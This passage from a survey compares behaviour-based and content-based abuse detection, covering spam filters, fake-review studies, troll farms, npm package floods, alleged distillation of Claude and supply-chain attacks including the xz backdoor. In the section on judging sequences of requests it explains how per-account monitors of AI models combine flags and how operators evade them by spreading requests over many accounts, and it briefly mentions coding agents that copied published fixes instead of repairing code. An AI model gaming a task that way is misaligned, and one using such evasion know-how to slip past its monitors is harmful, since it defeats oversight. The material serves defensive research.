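SpamTracker's results were modest. A threshold that flagged about 5% of the mail the provider had accepted caught only 10% of the mail it had rejected. The system did better as a supplement to the provider's filters, giving high scores to 65 of the 620 messages they had accepted from senders that later appeared on a blacklist. Ramachandran and colleagues couldn't calculate a reliable false positive rate, because as much as 15% of the accepted mail was spam. The system also had little data on senders that wrote to only one domain in the window, and half of the accepted mail came from such senders.

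SNARE, the system by Hao and colleagues, used 13 signals, including the sender's network, its distance from the recipient and how many other mail senders had neighboring addresses. It looked at the length of a message but never at the words. The data came from the security company McAfee, whose server recorded about 25 million messages a day over two weeks in 2007. Hao and colleagues set the system to catch 70% of spam and measured how much legitimate mail it wrongly flagged:

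| Evidence available | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| The sender's network alone | 0.76% |
| The first packet of the connection | 0.44% |
| The same, plus message length and number of recipients | 0.29% |
| The same, plus the previous 24 hours | 0.20% |
| All signals, for senders absent from the training data | 5.2% |

A day of history cut the false positive rate by less than half compared with the first two kinds of message data combined, but the false positive rate for new senders was 26 times the overall rate.

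These rates probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Hao and colleagues tested only messages that McAfee had confidently labeled as spam or legitimate, which leaves out the hard cases. They also assumed that McAfee's labels were correct.

SNARE's detection and false-positive rates were useful for email partly because about 95% of it was spam. In a million messages, SNARE would catch 665,000 pieces of spam and wrongly flag about 100 legitimate messages. On a forum with 10,000 comments, 100 of them recycled, a detector with the same rates would catch 70 recycled comments and wrongly flag about 20 honest ones. At SNARE's false-positive rate for new senders, it would wrongly flag more than 500 honest comments.

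### Fake reviews on Yelp

The best-known comparison of words and behavior uses reviews from Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses. Yelp filters out reviews it considers suspicious but keeps them public. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) used these reviews to check a very promising earlier result.

In the earlier study, Ott and colleagues paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write a favorable review of a Chicago hotel. A classifier that counted words and pairs of words distinguished the paid reviews from 400 TripAdvisor reviews with 89.6% accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues tried the same method on Yelp reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. It distinguished filtered from unfiltered reviews with 67.8% accuracy for restaurants and 64.4% for hotels, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained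 on the paid workers' reviews was only 53% to 55% accurate on Yelp.

The paid workers used noticeably different words from real guests, perhaps because they knew little about the hotels and had no stake in being believed. The reviews that Yelp filtered used mostly the same words as the others but overused a few, such as "us", "nice" and "deal".

Mukherjee and colleagues then gave the classifier five facts about each reviewer: the most reviews they had posted in a day, their share of positive ratings, the average length of their reviews, how far their ratings differed from other people's, and how similar their two most similar reviews were. Some of these differed greatly between reviewers with a filtered review and those without one. Three-quarters of those with one had posted six or more reviews in a day, while 90% of those without one had never posted more than three.

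| Evidence | Accuracy, hotels | Accuracy, restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Reviewer behavior | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 84.8% | 86.1% |

Behavioral features worked far better than the words of the reviews, and adding the words to them helped only a little. But two of the five behavioral features, length and similarity, come from the text of the reviews. Removing length from the combined classifier lowered its accuracy by four to five points, more than removing any other behavioral feature, while removing the daily maximum lowered it by less than two. So some of the advantage came from looking at a reviewer's texts together instead of one at a time.

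The accuracy figures are also based on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, but Yelp had filtered only about 14%. At that rate, Yelp would have filtered only about half of the restaurant reviews that the combined classifier flagged.

### Whether Yelp's labels were right

Mukherjee and colleagues didn't know which reviews were fake, so they used Yelp's filtering decisions as labels. They concluded from their results that Yelp's filter probably relies on behavior. If it does, a classifier that also uses behavior has an unfair advantage. Suppose Yelp filtered every review posted after midnight. A classifier that knew the posting times would score 100%, even if all of those reviews were honest.

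Mukherjee and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They left out data that filtering could change, such as how many "useful" votes a review received, since few people see a filtered review. They also argued that honest people are unlikely to show the suspicious behaviors, and that Yelp wouldn't have kept an ineffective filter for years. Using a statistical test, they confirmed that the behaviors were strongly associated with filtering. But the association would also appear if Yelp filtered people for those behaviors, whether or not their reviews were fake.

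The overused words are slightly better evidence because they fit earlier research on how people write when they lie, but Yelp's filter may also take wording into account.

The paid workers' reviews were certainly fake, but each worker wrote only one, so there was no behavior over time to study. The Yelp reviewers had histories, but their labels were uncertain. A better test would use accounts that investigators had caught selling reviews. Yelp had already run a sting operation against businesses that bought reviews.

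Another study looked at more than 316,000 Yelp reviews of Boston restaurants. According to Small Business SEM's *4 Things That Tend To Trigger Yelp's Review Filter*, Yelp more often filtered reviews that were short, gave one or five stars, or came from infrequent reviewers or accounts without a photo. This supports the guess that the filter considers the account as well as the text. But many honest people who join a site to praise one restaurant also share these traits.

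Later work continued to combine the two kinds of evidence. *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020) looks for combinations of the two that improve accuracy and label fewer genuine reviews as fake. Confusingly, it uses "contextual" to mean the text of the review.

### Popular posts on troll-farm pages

In 2019, Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen wrote an internal report on troll farms, organized groups that post provocative material for money or influence. Recycled content was central to the problem he studied. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Facebook's fake, troll-farm Christians* (2021) quotes MIT Technology Review's account of the report. Groups in Kosovo and Macedonia were running about 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences. The pages reached 140 million US users a month, 75% of whom had never followed any of them. Facebook's recommendation system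 had put the posts in their feeds.

Part of Allen's explanation was that Facebook didn't penalize unoriginal posts. The operators copied popular posts from other pages and sites because a post that had spread widely once would probably do so again. In an internal presentation quoted by beSpacific's *Facebook allows stolen content to flourish its researchers warned*, Allen wrote that a page seeking followers needed to ask only one question about a post: "Has it gone viral in the past?" A monitor that scored quality by popularity would have favored these posts.

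The troll farms were part of a larger pattern of reused content on Facebook. Geek News Central's *Facebook Allowed Plagiarized Content on its Platform* (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that at one point in 2018 about 40% of the traffic to Facebook pages went to pages that had stolen or repurposed most of their content.

Allen later wrote a program to find groups of pages that post in close coordination and address speakers of languages rarely used where the pages' operators live. The journalist Karen Hao (2021) reports in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* that the program found over 2,000 such pages in Cambodia and Vietnam. Facebook called the analysis flawed and said many of the pages hadn't earned money on its platform.

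Coordination doesn't reveal a motive. A Facebook executive responded to the 2019 report by saying that the pages belonged to spammers who wanted money, and that treating them as political operations helped nobody. Hao replies that spammers and political operations often behave alike. A page may post celebrity gossip for months, then switch to politics during an election because politics gets more clicks. Coordination can also be innocent, as when a chain of local radio stations posts the same announcement on all its pages.

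Platformer's *All the most popular posts on Facebook are plagiarized* reports that, according to Facebook, reposting alone didn't break its rules, and the company needed evidence of deception to remove such posts. Under some of its newer rules, a page's behavior can provide that evidence. Facebook penalizes pages that gain followers on one subject and then switch to another, or that operate from one country while posing as local to another. A monitor that saw only a single post couldn't enforce either rule.

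### Token farming and distillation

Two more recent campaigns posed the same detection problem with little or no recycled content. In the first, in late 2025, someone flooded the JavaScript registry npm with automatically generated packages to collect rewards from Tea.xyz, a system that gives open-source developers a cryptocurrency token. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* calls it one of the largest package floods in open-source registry history. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* notes that earlier reports had counted about 80,000 packages from 18 accounts, an average of more than 4,000 per account.

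AWS says its system detected a spike in these packages after the company improved how it analyzes patterns across the registry. CyberInsider reports that the packages had similar names, minimal or duplicated code, and files that linked them to tea.xyz wallets. OSV's *MAL-2025-67663* (2025), a public record of one package, says that packages in the campaign typically contained scripts for publishing more packages under random names. A careful reviewer might have questioned such a script in a single package, but similar names and shared code are informative only when a defender compares many packages. The duplicated code seems to have been filler, so most of it probably wasn't recycled from someone else's legitimate work.

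The second campaign involved requests to an AI model, allegedly for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is common and legitimate, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using it on Claude without permission. It counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

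The campaign did not need to recycle any content. A request to explain a piece of code could come from a student or from a company collecting training data, and the right answer would be the same. The two senders differ in how many requests they make, how those requests relate to each other and what they do with the answers. The company that runs the model usually cannot see the last of these.

### Judging a sequence of requests

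A monitor that sees only one request at a time can't notice a campaign of this kind. One that keeps an account's history can, but it needs a sensible way to combine its verdicts. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests, and the defender suspends any account with at least one flag. An honest user who sends 670 requests has this chance of suspension:

1 − 0.999⁶⁷⁰ ≈ 49%

A false positive rate that seems low for one request is therefore far too high for a long history. If the defender waits for five flags instead, the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent account falls to about 0.06%. This approach can work well even if the monitor misses most individual requests. Suppose it flags only 2% of the requests in a distillation campaign. A campaign account that sends 670 requests will get about 13 flags on average, with a chance of over 99% that it gets at least five.

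The example assumes that flags are independent, which is unrealistic. An honest user whose job involves unusual requests will set off the same false alarm repeatedly. Someone who tests AI models for a living, for example, might easily get five flags in a morning.

An operator can also spread the requests over more accounts. A campaign account that sent only ten requests would almost never get five flags, so the defender would have to link the accounts first, perhaps by payment details or by similarities between their requests. SpamTracker's comparison of targets across 115 domains was an early attempt at this kind of linking.

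The order of events can be as informative as their number. Downloading a patch and submitting a repair are each ordinary for a coding agent, but doing the first and then the second revealed agents that had copied published fixes.

### Senders with no history, or a stolen one

Behavioral evidence is weakest for someone who acts only once. SNARE, for example, has a high false positive rate for new senders. A plagiarist with a single essay is even harder to judge, because there may be no similar senders to compare. Some defenders also lack the necessary records. *Credible Review Detection with Limited Information using Consistency Features* (Mukherjee, Dutta and Weikum, 2017) presents a method designed for sites where rich information about reviewers may not be available.

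A hijacked account poses the opposite problem, since it comes with a good history that someone else earned. Suppose a member posts 1,000 honest comments over ten years, and then a thief posts 20 scams from the account in an hour. A reputation based on the account's whole history will hardly change, because only about 2% of its comments are scams, even though all the comments from the last hour are. A defender can catch this by comparing an account's recent conduct with its past, although people also change their habits when they start a new job or move abroad.

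Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer who knew about SpamTracker's short, six-hour window could exploit it, for example by sending more slowly. A defender may therefore need several windows, but each additional one creates more chances for false alarms.

Large email providers told Hao and colleagues that one of the biggest emerging threats was spam from webmail accounts. This spam comes from the same network addresses as ordinary people's mail, so an address's reputation is a poor guide to any one message. Hao and colleagues expected that such cases would need more sophisticated signals. On Facebook, a page can also change owners without a break-in, because operators of spam pages sell them along with their audiences.

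### Patient imitators

An adversary can always copy honest behavior closely enough to avoid detection, but doing so limits what the adversary can gain. Suppose an account costs c dollars, posts n items a day, earns v dollars per item and lasts d days before the site removes it. It makes a profit only if:

n × v × d > c

If an account costs $1 and each copied post earns one cent, an account that posts 50 times a day pays for itself in two days. If it can post only twice a day without standing out, it needs 50 days. The site benefits even if it never catches the account, because the copier has to post less, wait longer or buy more accounts.

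This protection is weak when a single success is worth a lot. Someone who wants to get one harmful change into widely used software can spend a year making honest contributions first. The protection also depends on legitimate behavior staying hard to imitate. Hao and colleagues were writing about botnets whose owners couldn't easily move them between networks, but an AI agent that runs a forum account doesn't have that constraint.

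### Honest people with unusual habits

A tourist who reviews eight restaurants on the flight home may look like a paid reviewer. In the Yelp data, about 10% of the reviewers without a filtered review had posted more than three reviews in one day. A rule against posting more than three a day would have affected roughly 3,300 apparently honest reviewers.

Other honest users always look unusual, such as a night-shift nurse who posts at odd hours or a newsletter that sends thousands of identical messages to people who asked for them. If a monitor learns what is normal from the majority, it will repeatedly flag the same minorities by mistake. The difference between SNARE's new and established senders shows that an overall false positive rate can hide this.

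Hao and colleagues found that SNARE's mistakes were concentrated too, with ten networks sending 30% to 40% of the legitimate mail it wrongly flagged on a typical day. Exempting the 50 networks with the most mistakes cut the false positive rate from 0.20% to 0.14%, but it also exempted the roughly 11% of spam that came from those networks. The worst ten networks changed from day to day, so the list of exemptions would have needed regular updates.

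The consequences of a flag matter as much as the rate. Hao and colleagues suggest putting suspicious mail in a slower queue, where more thorough filters can examine it before it is discarded. An honest sender's mail is then delayed rather than lost. A forum could similarly delay a suspicious account's posts until a moderator reviews them, provided the moderator can keep up.

### Privacy

A defender has to record senders' conduct to judge it. SNARE is in one respect less intrusive than an ordinary spam filter, because it never reads the words of a message. But records of who wrote to whom, and when, can still reveal a job search or an illness. SpamTracker would need to collect such records from many organizations. To save bandwidth, the SpamTracker paper suggests sending summaries to the central server instead of full logs, which would also reduce how much information the server receives about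 individual senders.

How long a defender needs to keep records depends on the adversary. SNARE got its lowest false positive rate with only 24 hours of history, so a mail provider could delete the details soon afterward. A forum that wants to catch someone who reposts one old comment a month would have to keep records for years, most of them about members who had never copied anything.

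## Code review: authentic code with a harmful change

Unlike a forum that receives a comment, a project that receives a code change has the previous version and can see exactly what the contributor changed. This matters because most of a malicious version is authentic code that other people wrote and tested. The payload may be only a few lines long, and the authentic code around it makes it harder to detect if a monitor scores the whole file.

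### What a reviewer sees

*Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) describes how software usually reaches users. Contributors change the source code in a repository, a build system turns the source into a package, and a distribution platform such as npm delivers the package. A reviewer of a proposed change sees a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. A release archive contains whole files, some of which the release tools generated. An installed package may contain only compiled code, which is hard for people to read. Most users download the package without ever looking at a diff.

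Suppose a public library has a 400-line program that emails members three days before a book is due. A contributor sends in a new copy of the program, in which one line reads:

`reminder_days = 30`

Someone reading the whole file would probably approve it. Thirty days is a plausible setting, and the other 399 lines have worked for years, so it's tempting to skim them. The diff contains only this:

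`- reminder_days = 3`
`+ reminder_days = 30`

A diff against an older copy shows the reviewer what changed, but not whether the change is malicious, since the library's maintainers may have intended it. The diff is useful only if the older copy is trustworthy. Long diffs are also harder to check. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that a release of the file server vsFTPd that attackers had tampered with differed from the previous release by 1,407 lines in five files.

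### Amalfi's three checks on npm packages

In 2021, developers published about 100,000 package versions on npm every week, too many for people to read. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (Sejfia and Schäfer, 2022) presents Amalfi, a system that flags versions for closer inspection. It combines a classifier, a search for clones of known malware, and a tool that rebuilds packages from their public source code.

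The classifier uses eleven features, such as whether a package connects to the network or runs a script during installation, and how most of these features changed since the previous version. For example, version 0.0.3 of a web framework called jasmin handled passwords, encoded data and read cookies. Many legitimate packages do all three, but version 0.0.2 did none of them.

Sejfia and Schäfer ran Amalfi on all 96,287 versions published in one week and found 95 malicious ones that nobody had reported. They tried three types of classifier, of which a decision tree did best:

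| Part | Contribution | Errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Found 78 of the 95 | 1,017 false alarms, 932 of them on the first day | Any package |
| Rebuild | Cleared 81 of those false alarms | No known case of clearing malware | Packages with public source that rebuild exactly |
| Clone search | Found 5 that every classifier missed | No false alarms | Exact copies of known malware |

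The first day's count of false alarms is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't inspect every flagged package and assumed the others were harmless. They retrained the classifier each day on the new results. Over the other six days, the decision tree raised 85 false alarms and found 44 malicious versions, so about a third of its flags were correct. In a separate test on known packages, 98% of its flags were correct, but more than a third of the packages tested were malicious. It missed 57% of the malware in that test. The one-week trial can't show how much malware it missed, because nobody read the packages it didn't flag.

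Attackers usually keep malicious code out of public repositories, so a package that matches a rebuild from its public source is probably harmless. Sejfia and Schäfer knew of no exception in 2022, but an attack that alters the source itself, like the one on Red Hat in 2026, could produce one.

A failed rebuild is much less informative than a successful one. Like a missing record of origin, it is almost no evidence of malware, because many packages don't link to their source or record which version of the build tools they need. Only about 8% of the decision tree's false alarms could be rebuilt. Sejfia and Schäfer cite two earlier studies with similar findings. Goswami and colleagues found that npm packages often differ from their source in irrelevant ways, and Vu and colleagues concluded that a mismatch in a Python package is weak evidence on its own.

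Amalfi's clone search applies copy detection to malware. Attackers often publish the same malicious package under many names, so Amalfi hashes everything in a package except its name and version number. The search found 17 clones on the last day, though the decision tree had also flagged most of them. Like Slashdot's filter, it misses any copy that isn't exact.

### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

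In August 2020, Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested whether people who review changes to Linux would notice a harmful one. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, defines a hypocrite commit as a small recorded change to a project's code that fixes a minor problem but creates a serious one. A security flaw often needs several conditions, and some may already be present in the code, so an apparently helpful fix can supply the last one. Wu and Lu counted more than 6,000 places in Linux where some of the conditions for one common type of flaw were already present.

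The researchers claimed to have shown that the method was practical. They also estimated from past patches that maintainers caught only about 19% of these flaws in one category that is especially hard to review. A 2021 conference accepted the paper.

The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) gives a different account of the experiment. The researchers sent four patches under two false names. A maintainer accepted one, which was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code and failed to write a harmful change. Another copied a bad patch that someone had submitted earlier, and the maintainers quickly recognized it as invalid. Reviewers also found the errors in the other two patches, and one reviewer tried to teach the apparent beginner how to write the patch properly.

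Linux reviewers therefore caught all three harmful patches. This undermines the claim that the experiment worked, but three patches are too few to estimate a detection rate. A review process that missed half of such patches would still catch three in a row one time in eight. The 19% estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with this result, because it covers only a difficult category and comes from past patches, most of which weren't meant to deceive anyone.

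Many developers objected that the researchers had experimented on volunteers without their consent. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work*, Wu and Lu (2020) apologized for a misleading abstract. The university withdrew the paper in April 2021.

### The cost of distrusting a whole university

That same month, someone from the same research group sent Linux a new batch of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment. The sender denied it, but Kroah-Hartman asked the community to reject everything from the university and proposed undoing its earlier contributions. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the board's findings were comprehensive except that they missed one email address, which a visiting student had used to send four patches.

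The board reported what developers found when they re-examined 435 past commits:

| Result | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect and removed at the author's request | 1 |

The 39 include the experiment's correct patch, which the maintainers removed because it was submitted under a false name. Excluding that patch, 64 of the 435 commits, or about 15%, had been wrong at some point. An incorrect fix isn't necessarily sabotage, and the board used a separate label for attempted hypocrite commits. The board also had no comparison group, so the count can't show whether the university's patches were worse than other people's.

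TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* quotes Kroah-Hartman thanking over 80 developers for their work. If each commit took half an hour to re-examine, the total would be about 220 hours. The developers found 38 faults that still needed fixing, about one for every 11 commits they re-examined, but they might have found just as many by checking older commits from anyone.

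Undoing patches without checking them would also have been a mistake, because removing a correct patch brings back the bug it fixed. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a report that Kroah-Hartman's first list had 190 patches, most of which turned out to be acceptable. In the discussion below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader argued that a project should immediately undo everything suspicious until someone has cleared it. Another replied that nobody can blindly undo 400 patches made over several years. The first reader's policy makes more sense when a project has found one harmful change and expects others like it, but here developers had found none in the accepted code.

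A ban on the university's email addresses wouldn't have stopped the experiment, because the researchers had used Gmail accounts. It would mostly have affected people who sent patches under their own names.

### Flagging unusual commits

A project can look for individual changes that don't fit its history instead of distrusting everyone at one institution. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that does this without reading the code. It checks, for example, whether a commit is unusually large, whether it changes sensitive files such as build settings, and whether its author has worked on those files before. The tool also rates each author as trusted or untrusted, based on evidence such as account age and the number of earlier commits. It flags a commit only if it looks suspicious under enough of the tool's rules.

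Gonzalez and colleagues tried the tool on 15 repositories that each contained a known malicious commit, and it flagged eight of those commits. Thirteen of the repositories had the same malware, so this is closer to a test on three attacks than on fifteen. The eight commits were 7% of the 114 that the tool flagged. In another test, on 100 repositories with no known malicious commits, it flagged less than 1% of commits in 56 repositories and less than 5% in 99. In both tests, the researchers had chosen the tool's settings using the same data they tested it on, so it may do worse on new projects.

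Many of the flags were on routine work. In the web framework Angular.js, the tool flagged 34 of 8,978 commits, mostly updates to development tools or to other packages the project used. Half of the flagged commits referred to an accepted proposal or a reported issue, which helped explain them. A maintainer could dismiss such a flag quickly, but after dismissing 30 in a row, they may not look carefully at the next.

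All seven commits that the tool missed came from authors it rated as trusted. So did six of the eight it caught, but it found those by other signs. An author's good record therefore removed one reason for suspicion but didn't hide every attack.

Ganz and colleagues later looked for unusual patterns across a whole project instead of judging one commit at a time. Their method builds a graph connecting developers, files and commits, and learns what normal collaboration looks like. Shree's *Can You Trust the Commit?* reports their results on 19 real backdoors. The graph method found 15 and wrongly flagged about 46 of the 6,656 commits in the test (0.70%), while their own version of Anomalicious found 5 and wrongly flagged about 263 (3.96%). Measured per project, however, the graph method had a slightly higher false positive rate, 10.75% against 9.77%.

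Timing can also help reviewers spot a forged change. Shree notes that one of the forged changes to PHP in 2021 arrived at six in the morning, although the previous 20 commits had all come after six in the evening. An unusual hour is a reason to ask the supposed author about the change, but it doesn't prove forgery, since people sometimes get up early.

### The xz backdoor

The xz backdoor came from a contributor with a long and useful record. Most Linux systems include the xz project's compression library, which one volunteer maintained almost alone for years. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstructed how an account called Jia Tan, active from October 2021 to March 2024, became a second maintainer. In 2022 the account mostly contributed code, and in 2023 it took on maintenance work such as translations and the build system. Other accounts, probably fake, added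 pressure and credibility. By the time of the attack, Jia Tan had been able to change the repository directly for more than a year.

In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor that could give its owner access to other people's computers through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely. Most of the harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), the file that activated it was only in the release archive. Linux distributions use such archives to build the packages their users install.

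Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later. He had noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new library, compared with 0.299 seconds before. Freund at first thought that someone had compromised Debian's package, but later traced the problem to xz itself. By then, the malicious versions had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

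### Which check could have caught it, and when

The xz project could have checked Jia Tan's identity before the account gained direct access to the repository in 2022. But open-source projects often don't know who their contributors are. Ladisa and colleagues point out that even anonymous accounts gain trust through good contributions. An identity check at xz would also have turned away honest volunteers who wanted privacy. After the discovery, knowing which account had made the changes helped people decide which other changes to inspect. Freund thought it more likely that the committer was involved than that someone had broken into the committer's computer, because the account had discussed supposed fixes for the errors on several mailing lists.

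Jia Tan's behavior gave little warning, since most of the work was useful. The surrounding accounts are more suspicious in retrospect. Przymus and Durieux found several that contributed code related to the attack and then went silent, though many honest people also fix one problem and never return. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that the deception probably went well beyond the xz repository and this one persona, so the project's records may show only part of the pattern.

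Content review might have caught the attack in February 2024, when the disguised test data entered the repository. Developers test a compression library on damaged and unusual files, so a reviewer would expect some to be unreadable. But Freund noticed that no test in the first malicious version used the disguised files. A reviewer who asked which test needed them would have had good reason to delay the release.

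Reviewers had another chance a little later, with the release archive. The archives came with signature files, but as with the TanStack packages, a genuine signature didn't help, because the signer was a real maintainer. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the file that activated the backdoor. This was probably the best opportunity to catch the attack before anyone installed the release. But as Przymus and Durieux explain, release archives normally differ from the repository because the release tools add files, so someone would have had to account for each difference, or rebuild the archive with the same tools and check which differences remained.

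Freund's method detected the backdoor only after it was running on some computers. It depended on someone noticing a half-second delay and being curious enough to investigate.

### Comparing how two versions behave

Kokkonis and colleagues automated a similar comparison. Their tool, Lily, runs the old and new versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs and records their system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Lily reports a possible backdoor if an input causes the new version to make a combination of system calls that is abnormal for that version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input.

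They put known backdoors into 13 commits and 50 releases of open-source programs, and ran each test 20 times for ten minutes:

| Stage | Runs that detected the backdoor | Runs on harmless versions with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single commits | 90% | 0.2% |
| Releases | 83% | 4.3% |

Among 10,000 releases with one backdoor, Lily would probably catch the backdoor and would also raise about 430 false alarms. But most of its false alarms came from a few releases, and Lily flags the lines responsible, so each alarm should be fairly quick to check. For vsFTPd, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

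The xz backdoor wasn't in the test, and Lily might well have missed it. The backdoor responded only to someone with a secret key, which randomly generated inputs are very unlikely to match. In the projects Kokkonis and colleagues studied, the inputs also reached only about a third of the changed code on average. Lily would probably also miss the change in the library's reminder program, because the program would make the same system calls whether it waited 3 days or 30.

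### A language model reviews xz

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which two OpenAI models compared compiled versions of the xz library from before and after the attack. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each summarized the differences, then used the other's summary to judge whether the update was malicious. Both models highlighted the harmful functions in their summaries, but only GPT-5 reached the right verdict. GPT-5 mini failed to recognize the importance of those functions when it read GPT-5's summary.

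This result is promising because the models worked from compiled code, where harmful changes are hardest for people to see. But the attack had been public for more than a year, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. Testing one malicious update also doesn't measure how often the model would wrongly flag harmless ones. At npm's 2021 volume, a reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless updates would raise about 1,000 false alarms a week.
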